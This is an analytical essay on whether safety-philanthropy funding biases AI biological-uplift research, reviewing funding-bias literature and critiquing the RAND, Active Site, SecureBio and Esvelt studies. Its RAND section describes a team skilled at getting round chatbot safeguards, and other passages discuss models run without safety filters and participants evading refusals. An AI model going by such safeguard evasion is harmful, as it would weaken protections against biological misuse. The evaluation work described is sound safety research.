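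Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference. The Cochrane review found that industry studies were no worse at randomizing patients or following them up, and were better at blinding (hiding who got which treatment). A well-run uplift trial could therefore still reflect its funder's preferences through the choice of question or comparison. The review also found that results and conclusions agreed less often in industry studies, with a risk ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98), though only six papers examined this. This is good evidence that funding can affect how researchers interpret a result as well as the result itself.

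Results and conclusions can even move in opposite directions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal studies and found larger benefits in the studies without industry money. Yet 18 of 19 industry papers had conclusions favouring the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others. That difference was slightly too small to be statistically significant, but someone who read only the conclusions would probably have thought that industry studies found the drugs more effective.

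Tobacco is the extreme case. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero describes a 1998 study with Deborah Barnes of 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. They tested whether a review's conclusion was predicted by its quality, peer review, topic, year, or authors' ties to the tobacco industry. Only the industry ties predicted the conclusion. Reviews that found passive smoking harmless were about 90 times as likely to have authors with industry ties as those that found harm.

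That figure is a ratio of odds, which can be much larger than a ratio of percentages. If 80% of one group and 50% of another reach some conclusion, the percentages differ by a factor of 1.6 but the odds differ by a factor of 4. Even so, the tobacco result is far larger than any in the drug trials. Nutrition seems to fall in between. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an analysis in which studies paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely as those without industry money to report favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

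The tobacco case is also persuasive because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of internal documents, so historians know how the companies got these results. Bero describes lawyers who chose projects and helped design them. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory and kept some of its findings secret, including evidence that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. One industry research centre awarded two sets of grants. Outside scientists reviewed one set, and 70% of those projects studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Company executives approved the other set, and almost two-thirds of those projects dealt with second-hand smoke. The externally reviewed projects made the centre look respectable, and the ones executives approved gave the industry material for government hearings.

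Without such documents, a table of funders and conclusions can show only an association, not which side is wrong. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) examined 17 reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain, a literature small enough to resemble research on bio uplift. Two researchers classified the conclusions without knowing who had funded the reviews. Authors without food-industry ties linked the drinks to weight gain in 10 of 12 conclusions, compared with 1 of 6 for authors with such ties.

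Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues considered whether the independent authors could have been the biased ones and thought it unlikely, partly because newer and better trials also pointed to harm. Looking to better evidence was the right way to settle the question. If safety-funded researchers turn out to be more worried about AI than others, only better measurements could show whether they are too worried or the others are too relaxed.

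Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues put reviews that called the evidence inconclusive in the same category as reviews that found no link, and Mandrioli and colleagues similarly counted inconclusive reviews as favourable to sweeteners. This is reasonable when an industry benefits from doubt. It would be more questionable for bio uplift, where some people read an underpowered null result as reassurance and others as a reason for caution. Whoever sorts the studies should choose a rule for inconclusive results before looking at who funded them.

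### Bias without a product to sell

All of this evidence concerns companies with something to sell, so it supports the capture hypothesis less strongly than it supports the idea that company interests matter. Safety donors more closely resemble scientists with a favourite theory or campaigners for a good cause, and researchers have studied both groups.

Most research on the allegiance effect comes from psychotherapy, where the people who test a treatment have often invented it. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies) and found a correlation of 0.26 between researchers' preference for a therapy and how well it did, so preference accounted for about 7% of the variation in results. The size of the correlation also depended on whether the meta-analysts themselves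 believed in allegiance bias.

Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015) reviewed 240 trials in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*. Two of the reviewers judged each trial team's allegiance from the introduction, methods and references of its paper, without looking at the results. The treatment's apparent benefit, measured as an odds ratio, was 1.31 times as large (1.03 to 1.66) in trials by researchers with an allegiance to the treatment. It was 2.39 times as large when a researcher had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists. However, in 12 of the 30 sets of trials, the non-allegiant trials showed the larger benefit.

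The effect disappeared in the sets of trials where someone had checked that therapists delivered the treatment properly. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to reduce bias, but there were only nine such sets, and the confidence interval was wide enough to include an effect as large as the overall one.

These correlations could also arise without bias, if researchers prefer a therapy because it works better. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* therefore warns against treating a possible influence as a proven cause. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues tested this explanation in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, using 29 comparisons of therapies for post-traumatic stress disorder. The therapies' results differed little overall, so researchers had little true difference on which to base a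 preference, but their allegiance still explained 12% of the variation in results. This suggests that researchers' beliefs can shape their findings, although the study was small and could not assign beliefs at random.

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) is a more ambitious test. It uses an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams received the same data and produced 1,253 estimates of whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The researchers stated their views on immigration policy beforehand, and nobody was paying for a particular answer. After adjustment for factors such as discipline, pro-immigration teams gave more favourable estimates of immigration's effect than anti-immigration teams did. Five choices about how to set up the analysis accounted for about two-thirds of the gap.

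This would be very good evidence that researchers' beliefs can change their results without any pressure, but the finding may not hold up. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) reanalysed the data and argued that a coding error had removed 80 estimates that contradicted the pattern, all from four teams. With those estimates restored, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking* that there was no coding error. The average gap was small even before the adjustments. If four teams' estimates can remove the effect, it deserves little weight until someone repeats the experiment.

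Research on bias toward good causes has mostly dealt with how people cite results. Cope and Allison (2010) used the term "white hat bias" for distorting evidence to serve ends that people see as righteous. They chose two widely cited studies of sugary drinks and obesity because their mixed results let later authors pick the parts they liked. According to figures quoted in Lusk's *Do Scientists Mislead?*, 84.3% of the papers that cited one study exaggerated the evidence that cutting down on sugary drinks reduces obesity, and only 3.5% understated it. Of the papers that cited the other, 66.7% exaggerated the evidence and none understated it. Carelessness alone can't explain this, because careless authors would make mistakes in both directions.

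Ordinary enthusiasm for positive findings might explain some of it. James Lind Library's *Citation bias* reports a review in which articles with positive conclusions that supported their authors' hypotheses received 2.7 times as many citations as others. Catalog of Bias' *White hat bias* reports that, of 437 articles citing a COVID-19 trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir, 55.8% mentioned only benefits and 6.4% only harms. The articles' authors may have wanted to help, or may just have been hopeful.

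These studies weaken one of 1a3orn's better arguments. The Center for AI Safety overstated what the MIT class exercise had shown, but scientists also overstated studies of soft drinks, apparently without any donor wanting them to. Exaggerated citations are therefore poor evidence of who caused the exaggeration, though they are a good reason to read the original study.

A fair test would look for bias on every side. In *Understanding the public voices and researchers speaking into the 5G narrative*, de Vocht and Albers (2024) explain that they had sorted articles on whether 5G phone signals harm health by whether the authors reported links to industry or to campaigners. Critics accused them of labelling independent scientists as activists, but checking only for industry ties would have treated campaigners as neutral. Similarly, a study of AI bio uplift research that checked only for ties to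 safety donors would treat AI companies as neutral.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts in its simplest form. "Capture" here means that donors affect what researchers find, publish or write, not just which topics they study.

| Evidence | Capture by safety donors | Findings follow the evidence | Shared beliefs | Company interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
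| Published null results | Rare in safety-funded work | About as common as in similar studies with other funders | Published, but with more attention to possible flaws | Common when a company wants to release a model, rare when it gains from alarm |
| Outcome measures | Measures that make AI look dangerous, sometimes adopted after the results are in | Measures that suit the question and stay fixed | Measures that suit the researchers' fears or hopes, whoever pays | Measures that suit the company's plans |
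| Abstracts | More alarming than the results, mainly in safety-funded work | In line with the results | Slanted towards the authors' earlier views, whoever pays | Reassuring or alarming according to what the company needs |
| Follow-up of unwelcome results | Donors drop null results, or pay for new tests until one is alarming | Equal scrutiny of welcome and unwelcome results | More scrutiny of surprising results, whoever pays | Companies stop testing, or retest, when a result is costly |
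| Agreement with outsiders | Outsiders are less alarmed by the same kind of test | Everyone agrees once the tests are similar | People agree with those who share their views, whoever pays | Independent groups agree with one another and differ from companies |

Capture and shared beliefs predict similar things, so the most useful cases are people whose views don't match their funding. If a sceptic takes safety money and stays sceptical, as Montague did, that counts against capture. Experts who are alarmed without any safety funding also count against it, unless they got their views from the safety-funded literature.

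A researcher who gets a null result from a small trial and then runs a larger one may be looking for evidence of danger, or may be following standard statistical advice. It helps to ask whether the same researcher would have repeated an equally weak result that showed danger. Publishing the first small alarming result but repeating every small reassuring one is a double standard, though it could come from the researcher's beliefs as easily as from a donor's influence.

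People who disagree can guard against bias when they design a study. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* recommends trials in which supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side's treatment. Similarly, in an uplift trial, a worried researcher and a sceptic could agree on the tasks, the control group and the wording of the main conclusion before anyone sees the data.

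### How much a few studies can show

The two examples here use invented numbers to illustrate how much we could learn from the few uplift studies that exist, even if all went well.

Suppose a safety-funded trial produces a null result. Assume the researchers have a 0.2 chance of publishing it if donors discourage unwelcome findings, and a 0.6 chance if findings follow the evidence. The second figure is below 1 because researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished even when no funder objects. A published null result is then three times as likely if findings follow the evidence as it is under donor pressure.

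Someone who starts at even odds of capture should move to 1:3 after one published null. The probability of two independent published nulls is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 with capture and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 without it, so the odds become 1:9 and the probability of capture falls from 50% to 10%. If one team published both nulls under the same policy from the same donor, the second should count for less, because a team willing to publish one would probably publish the other.

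The calculation also assumes that there are no hidden null results. With these numbers, a null result has a 0.8 probability of going unpublished under capture and 0.4 without it, so each hidden null doubles the odds of capture. Three would almost cancel the two published nulls, bringing the odds back to 8:9. Eight would bring them to about 28:1 in favour of capture. Publicly registering trials before they begin would help a great deal, because outsiders could count those that were never published.

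Published null results can't test the weaker claim that donors only choose the topics. If a donor pays for research on AI and bioweapons but leaves the researchers alone, each null result would also have a 0.6 chance of publication. Because the two explanations predict the same thing, publishing more null results doesn't change the odds between them. Testing the weaker claim would require looking at which studies nobody paid for.

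For the second example, suppose there are twelve comparable studies, six with safety funding and six without. Five of the safety-funded studies (83%) and two of the others (33%) have alarming findings. Fisher's exact test, which works for small numbers, gives a 0.24 probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if funding made no difference.

With six studies in each group, only an almost complete split would be statistically significant at the usual cut-off of 0.05. A split of 6 of 6 against 1 of 6 would give a p-value of 0.015, but 6 against 2 would give 0.06 and 5 against 1 would give 0.08.

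The lack of a significant difference would not rule out a funding effect. If safety-funded studies had an 80% chance of reaching alarming conclusions and other studies had a 30% chance, a comparison of six studies from each group would detect the difference only about 16% of the time. A funding effect like the one Cochrane found in drug trials would be even harder to detect. If 60% of independent studies and 76% of safety-funded ones were alarming, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 125 studies in each group. Nobody is likely to run 250 comparable uplift trials, so how researchers handled individual results will usually be more informative than a tally by funder.

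## Controlled trials backed by safety philanthropy

Unlike the two MIT experiments, at least four studies by researchers with direct or institutional ties to safety philanthropy have compared people with AI to people without it. Three gave null results, and the fourth found a large benefit.

### RAND's attack-planning exercise

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. They recruited 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, and put them in teams of three. Over seven weeks, each team spent up to 80 hours per member writing a plan for one of four fictional attackers, such as a doomsday cult, without doing any laboratory work. The main comparison was between four teams that had only the internet and eight that also had one of two unnamed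 chatbots. Mouton and colleagues assigned these teams at random.

Eight judges with expertise in biology or security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the biology and security scores using a geometric mean, which penalises lopsided plans, so a plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while a plan with two 3s gets 3. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with AI averaged 3.30, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). The judges rated none of the plans satisfactory.

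Twelve teams is a very small sample. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of AI, so a chatbot could have moderately improved the plans without the exercise detecting it. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they could detect only differences of about one point.

The exercise is also weak evidence about novices, because RAND tried to put someone with biology experience on each of the twelve teams. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or chatbots used AI and scored only 2.12 and 1.25. No similar team worked without AI, so there is no way to tell whether it helped them.

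Despite these limits, the report's first key finding about the chatbots of mid-2023 is that attack planning "currently lies beyond their capability frontier", meaning they could not usefully help with it. That is too confident for a null result from twelve teams. The report is more careful in its closing pages, where it states that the results "could not disprove the existence of risk". The overstatement plays down the risk, whereas RAND's critics would expect the report to exaggerate it.

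Both chatbots also kept their safeguards. Most teams using one of them complained that it refused to answer detailed questions, and some went back to Google. The result may not apply to an open model retrained to answer everything, like the one in the MIT hackathon. Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that nobody should treat the findings as conclusive because the limitations were so extensive.

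Researchers looking for evidence of danger could have emphasised a more alarming score from RAND's study. When the first teams struggled to get useful answers, RAND added a team skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards. That team scored 5.24, the best of all fifteen. However, only four judges scored its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues checked the chat logs and concluded that the team owed its score to careful reading of scientific papers.

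Mouton and colleagues attribute the funding to "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" and name no donor. Open Philanthropy was one of RAND's supporters. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) lists a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023, partly for a research fund, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists $10.5 million that October. Open Philanthropy separately gave $14 million for biosecurity work. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decided how to spend all three gifts. The April gift arrived before the exercise that summer and could have paid for it, but the public record doesn't show whether it did. RAND's institutional grants are enough to count the study as backed by safety philanthropy.

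The donor kept funding RAND after the null result. It gave $2.5 million three months later, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* (2024), and another $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025). Some time after the first of these grants, it also gave $6 million to the RAND centre whose director had overseen this area of research, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. These gifts paid for broad programmes, so they are only weak evidence of how the donor felt about one report.

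RAND's study is evidence against the capture hypothesis, at least the version in which donors suppress unwelcome findings. It is also some evidence against an allegiance effect, since Jeff Alstott, the director who oversaw the work, warned senators about AI and biosecurity while the exercise was still running. Gryphon Scientific had also helped with the tests behind Anthropic's 2023 warning about chatbots before it helped RAND design the exercise, which found no benefit. RAND's exercise had a control group, and none was published for Anthropic's tests. That could explain the different results without any change in funding or in the researchers' beliefs.

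RAND had one incentive to publish a null result. The final report came out about a month after members of Congress had questioned the quality of RAND's research, and Mouton and colleagues cite the lawmakers' statement. A prominent alarming result would have invited more criticism.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Written plans don't test laboratory work, where tacit knowledge matters most. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biology-related subject.

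Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to use both AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. For the other group, Active Site blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI before they learned which group they were in.

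Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them the goal of each task but gave them no instructions. Participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks used harmless materials and did not connect to one another, so nobody could combine the products into anything dangerous.

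The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%). The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Moving one success from the internet-only group to the AI group would have reversed the order. Active Site published these rounded success rates for each task in its own summary:

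| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was larger (80% against 63%) and significant (P = 0.025). People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

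The trial was badly underpowered because fewer people succeeded than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 successes against 31. Experts had also predicted more successes and a clear benefit from AI. Given the actual number of successes, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a substantial one.

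In the chat logs, AI gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for molecular cloning, which may explain why it helped more with some tasks than others. The AI group asked for cloning materials sooner than the other group, but was no quicker to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone work conveys tacit knowledge better than reading about it.

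### Where bias could still get in

Active Site publicly registered its main outcome before the participants began, so the researchers could not look through the results and promote whichever outcome best suited them or a funder. They registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial had started, but before they knew which participants had used AI.

The researchers changed some rules after the trial began. On the second day, they introduced an easier pipetting standard for moving on to other tasks because few participants had met the original. After the trial, they lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level, explaining that participants had received too little material to reach it. They also switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers.

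Blinding makes these changes much less worrying. Two coordinators knew who was in which group and collected the samples, but they had no part in designing, assessing or analysing the trial. Other staff mixed samples from both groups before testing them. Someone who lowered a threshold could see that too few participants were passing, but not which group the change would help.

Participants knew whether they had AI, which could have affected their confidence or effort. By the final week, those without AI had become more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI thought it had helped less than they had believed in the second week.

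Using a one-sided test tilted the analysis slightly towards finding uplift. A one-sided test checks only whether the AI group did better, so it needs less evidence to find a benefit than a two-sided test, which checks for a difference in either direction, and it cannot show that AI did harm. The P-value of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would get at least four of the nine successes about 76% of the time. With a two-sided test, the significant cell culture result among regular attenders would have had a P-value of about 0.05, the usual cut-off.

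Hong and colleagues justified the one-sided test by saying they had a directional hypothesis. That is reasonable when the policy question is whether AI makes novices more capable, and they registered the choice in advance. The trial found no significant benefit on its main outcome, even though a critic could fairly say that the one-sided test made it easier than usual to find danger.

Because so few people had completed the core tasks, the researchers built a statistical model that combined all five. They did this after seeing the results, when preregistration and blinding did not restrict their choices. The model allowed for differences in participants' skill and in task difficulty, and it combined the data so that each task's result influenced the estimates of AI's effect on the others. The researchers estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by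 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range.

This estimate uses more of the data than the main outcome does, but it depends on more assumptions. The "typical" task is hypothetical, generalised from only five real ones. The interval includes both no effect and a reduction of about a quarter. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%, which is high enough for many people to think a benefit likely but well below the usual standard for claiming one.

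Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17.) This is much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because the same people appear in every step and anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. A small early lead could therefore persist through the later steps. The AI group may also have started with an advantage by chance. Fifteen of its members had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with seven in the other group, though a test of overall education levels found no significant imbalance.

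The abstract says AI was "associated with a modest performance benefit". This is a little too strong, because neither the main outcome nor any individual task showed a significant benefit in the full group, and the estimate of 1.42 comes from an analysis chosen after the results were known. "May have given a modest benefit" would have been fairer. The same sentence says AI "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures, which is too strong in the other direction, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling.

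Readers can correct for both problems from the abstract alone, which gives the null result first, labels the combined analysis as post hoc and reports the interval. The discussion is less careful. It says that AI access "did improve cell culture performance", although the registered test of that difference fell just short of significance in the full group.

### What the trial's funders could influence

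The trial had mixed funding from an industry body (the Frontier Model Forum), a safety philanthropy (Sentinel Bio) and a general foundation (the David and Lucile Packard Foundation). The forum's founding members include the three companies whose models Active Site tested.

The forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board, which advised on the design, considered whether publishing would be dangerous and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders were consulted about parts of the design but had no authority over it. Two funders still had more say than is ideal in whether the findings were published, although in this case the board authorised publication of a null result.

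The trial's connections went beyond funding. Hong and colleagues thank staff at six technology companies, SecureBio and RAND for helping design and run the trial. They include Anjali Gopal, the lead author of the 2023 hackathon paper, who had since joined Anthropic. SecureBio's Jasper Götting sat on the blinded committee that decided which participants had attended enough sessions for the secondary analysis. Many of the people involved had therefore worked on studies that pointed to danger, but the trial's main result still went against what most experts had expected.

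The result is good evidence that safety-linked researchers will publish a disappointing finding from an expensive trial. It is less useful for isolating the effect of safety money, because an AI company might welcome a finding of low uplift. If Sentinel Bio wanted an alarming result and the forum wanted a reassuring one, their interests might also have cancelled out. Neither had much opportunity to change the count of successes, since the assessors did not know who had used AI. The simplest explanation for that count is that it reflects the evidence.

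The researchers looked for a benefit in the secondary analyses, which fits the shared-beliefs explanation better. But they had good statistical reasons to look, so we can infer little about donors from the mildly slanted wording.

Active Site also has its own interest in the result. Its summary calls for regular repeats of the trial and invites funders to get in touch, and an uncertain result is a better reason to run another trial than a conclusive result in either direction.

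### Large gains on computer tasks

Before Active Site's participants entered the laboratory, SecureBio had reported a much more worrying result. On its Virology Capabilities Test, the best model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions chosen to suit each expert's speciality. The test's questions are about fixing problems in virology experiments, so it is closer to practical work than a textbook quiz, but a model's score does not measure uplift.

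To get credit for a question on the test, a person or model must pick out every correct statement from a list. Partly correct answers get no credit, so very low scores are common. On a question with four statements, someone who guessed blindly would be right one time in sixteen.

Nine people wrote the paper on the test, most of them at SecureBio or the Center for AI Safety, which had both received money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy funded the tougher comparison with groups of experts, which a donor interested only in alarming headlines would have had little reason to do, although a sceptic could say that the researchers chose a measure on which AI was bound to look impressive. The test results are about equally consistent with every explanation, because a model's high score could be accurate whoever paid to measure it.

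In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices questions from this test and seven other sets of tasks. SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and model testing to AI developers, collaborated on the study with co-authors at Oxford and Berkeley. Some tasks took minutes, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI group could use several models from different companies, and the control group could use the internet but not AI.

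Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a difference of 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.4. This is a large benefit, though novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The headline claim that they were "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) overstates the benefit, because 4.16 is an odds ratio rather than a ratio of accuracy rates.

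The gap was even wider on the virology test. Novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts who had the internet but no AI. Novices with AI also beat experts on two of the three other task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the virology test, so comparing them mixes the effect of AI with the effect of extra time. The comparison between novices with and without AI doesn't have this problem, because both groups had the same time limits.

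That comparison has weaknesses too. Ten people without a science background answered all the questions in six of the eight sets, and most questions went to only two of them. Each person alternated between working with and without AI, so differences in ability should largely cancel out. But the paper describes most of these ten as paid in-person staff, and some participants had experience in testing models or writing prompts, so they may have been better at using AI than the average novice. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and usually did one coding task each, either with or without AI.

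The exception was the longest task, which was to plan the construction of a virus. People without AI scored 58% and those with it scored 53%, which was not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper. If so, AI may help on other tasks partly by finding the right information, and a determined person with good sources would gain less from it.

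Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had "little difficulty" getting relevant information despite the models' safeguards. The figure does not really measure that, because it comes from an AI system that read the participants' written comments and counted the cases with no sign of such difficulty. None of the reflection questions printed in the paper were about safeguards, and many of the tasks were ordinary biology that no model had reason to refuse. Scale AI went further in its public summary, writing "nearly 90% indicating no meaningful barriers", which counts participants who did not mention a problem as having reported that there wasn't one.

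Zhang and colleagues also go beyond their findings in the discussion. They write that AI may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge", although no participant did laboratory work. They acknowledge that the effect on wet-lab work remains an open question. They still recommend that, before releasing models widely, governments and developers either show that the models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or add much stronger safeguards. That could be good policy, but it rests on a judgement about risk that the scores alone cannot support.

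The acknowledgements name no funder, but Grantable's *Securebio Inc*, which compiles US tax filings, lists $4.6 million in grants to SecureBio for 2023 and 2024. The largest were $1.9 million from Good Ventures and $1.2 million from the Aphorism Foundation. Scale AI's involvement makes this another mixed case. In its summary, the company argues that the industry needs more interactive, task-based testing, which is the kind of work it sells.

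Comparing this study with Active Site's trial is the best way to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the funder. Both used leading models from about mid-2025, compared novices with an internet-only group, and came out in February 2026. SecureBio staff co-wrote one and helped with the other. Yet AI more than tripled accuracy on the computer tasks in this study, while in Active Site's trial it made no detectable difference to whether novices completed the core laboratory work. Both studies had safety funding, so that funding cannot easily explain such different results. The difference in tasks explains them well, because a language model can help more with answering questions than with handling cells.

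The comparison is imperfect because the participants, time limits and scoring also differed. It also doesn't rule out that donors influence which kind of test gets done, though Sentinel Bio's support for a costly laboratory trial is a counterexample.

Funding explains less about the wording. Scale AI had a commercial reason to present the findings dramatically, and SecureBio had a reason rooted in its mission. The presentation therefore fits company interests, capture and shared beliefs about equally well. None of these is needed to explain the measured benefit, since even the low end of the confidence interval is a substantial effect.

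### A null result from a researcher known for warnings

Kevin Esvelt, who led the 2023 MIT experiments and co-founded SecureBio, got a null result of his own in a small study. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) tested whether AI could help experts recognise a biological danger not yet made public. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The danger was mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Esvelt had co-authored a report warning that they could be catastrophic, and before it came out in December 2024 he had a rare chance to test people and models that could not have read the answer.

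Esvelt gave twelve biologists with graduate training an hour to predict what would happen if someone released such bacteria. Ten could use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 as well as the web, and two had only the web. Several copies of the same Claude model then graded the answers using a marking scheme based on the report. The AI group averaged 28.5 out of 100, and the two without AI averaged 43.5. An old magazine article on the subject, graded the same way, scored 36.

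The difference was not statistically significant, and a control group of two people was too small to tell us much. If the scores varied equally in both groups, splitting the same twelve people six and six would have reduced the uncertainty by about a quarter. Another weakness is that Claude marked answers it had helped write. The AI group's answers were poor by any standard, which is reasonable evidence that this model did not readily lead experts to the danger, but the study cannot show whether the model made the answers worse.

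Esvelt then questioned the models himself while trying not to give anything away. Sonnet's summary of the conversation scored 80, and the summary by Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, scored 5. Based on this, he proposed four stages of danger. At the first stage, a model cannot reason about a threat even with help from someone who knows of it. At the second, it can do so only with that help. At the third, it could reveal the threat to an unsuspecting expert, and at the fourth, to anyone. He placed Haiku at the first stage and Sonnet at the second, and suggested that reaching the second stage could serve as an early warning.

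The idea is plausible, but one person who knew the answers held both conversations. Esvelt acknowledged that he might have leaked hints despite his efforts, and called the experiment a case study. Under his framework, even a reassuring result counts as a sign of approaching danger. If the ten biologists had done well with AI, Sonnet would have reached the third stage. They did badly, so Sonnet was placed at the second stage, and Haiku, which failed completely, at the first. No result from these twelve people could have proved the framework wrong, though later models still could by never reaching the third stage.

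A gift from the Aphorism Foundation and support from the MIT Media Lab funded the work. Esvelt states that the funders had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. He also discloses that he helped found SecureBio, which the foundation also supports, and that he previously worked with Anthropic on evaluations.

Esvelt reported in the study's abstract that biologists scored lower with AI than without it. Someone who published only alarming results would have left that out, so the study is evidence against suppression by donors or by the author. But he interpreted the scores in a way that kept his long-standing warning intact. Of the four explanations, shared beliefs fit this study best, because he would probably have interpreted the result the same way if someone else had funded it.

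## How safety-funded groups treated results for and against uplift

Esvelt's null result hardly changed his view of the danger. Active Site's much larger trial is a better test of whether people change their minds, because 77 people had written down their expectations. While the trial was under way, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, to find out what experts expected and how the result would affect their estimates of biological risk.

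### A surprising result and a small revision

The institute surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

| Forecasters | Internet only | AI and internet |
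|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts were more accurate than the virologists' but less accurate than the other group's. The virologists were the least accurate, but mainly because they overestimated novices' ability. They expected 30% of novices to succeed without AI, and expected AI to raise that share by only a third. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain.

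The institute also asked how likely it was that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, with a quarter of forecasters at 0.005% or below and a quarter at 1% or above. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

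The forecasters had expected about five times as many AI users to succeed as actually did, but this gave them only limited reason to lower their outbreak estimates, because the question also covers laboratory leaks and attacks by governments or trained scientists. Suppose a forecaster had attributed 0.2 of the 0.3 percentage points to those causes and 0.1 to novices with AI. Even if the trial had convinced this person that such novices posed no danger, their estimate would only have fallen to 0.2%. The trial tested models from mid-2025, while the question was about 2028. It could also easily have missed a doubling of novices' success.

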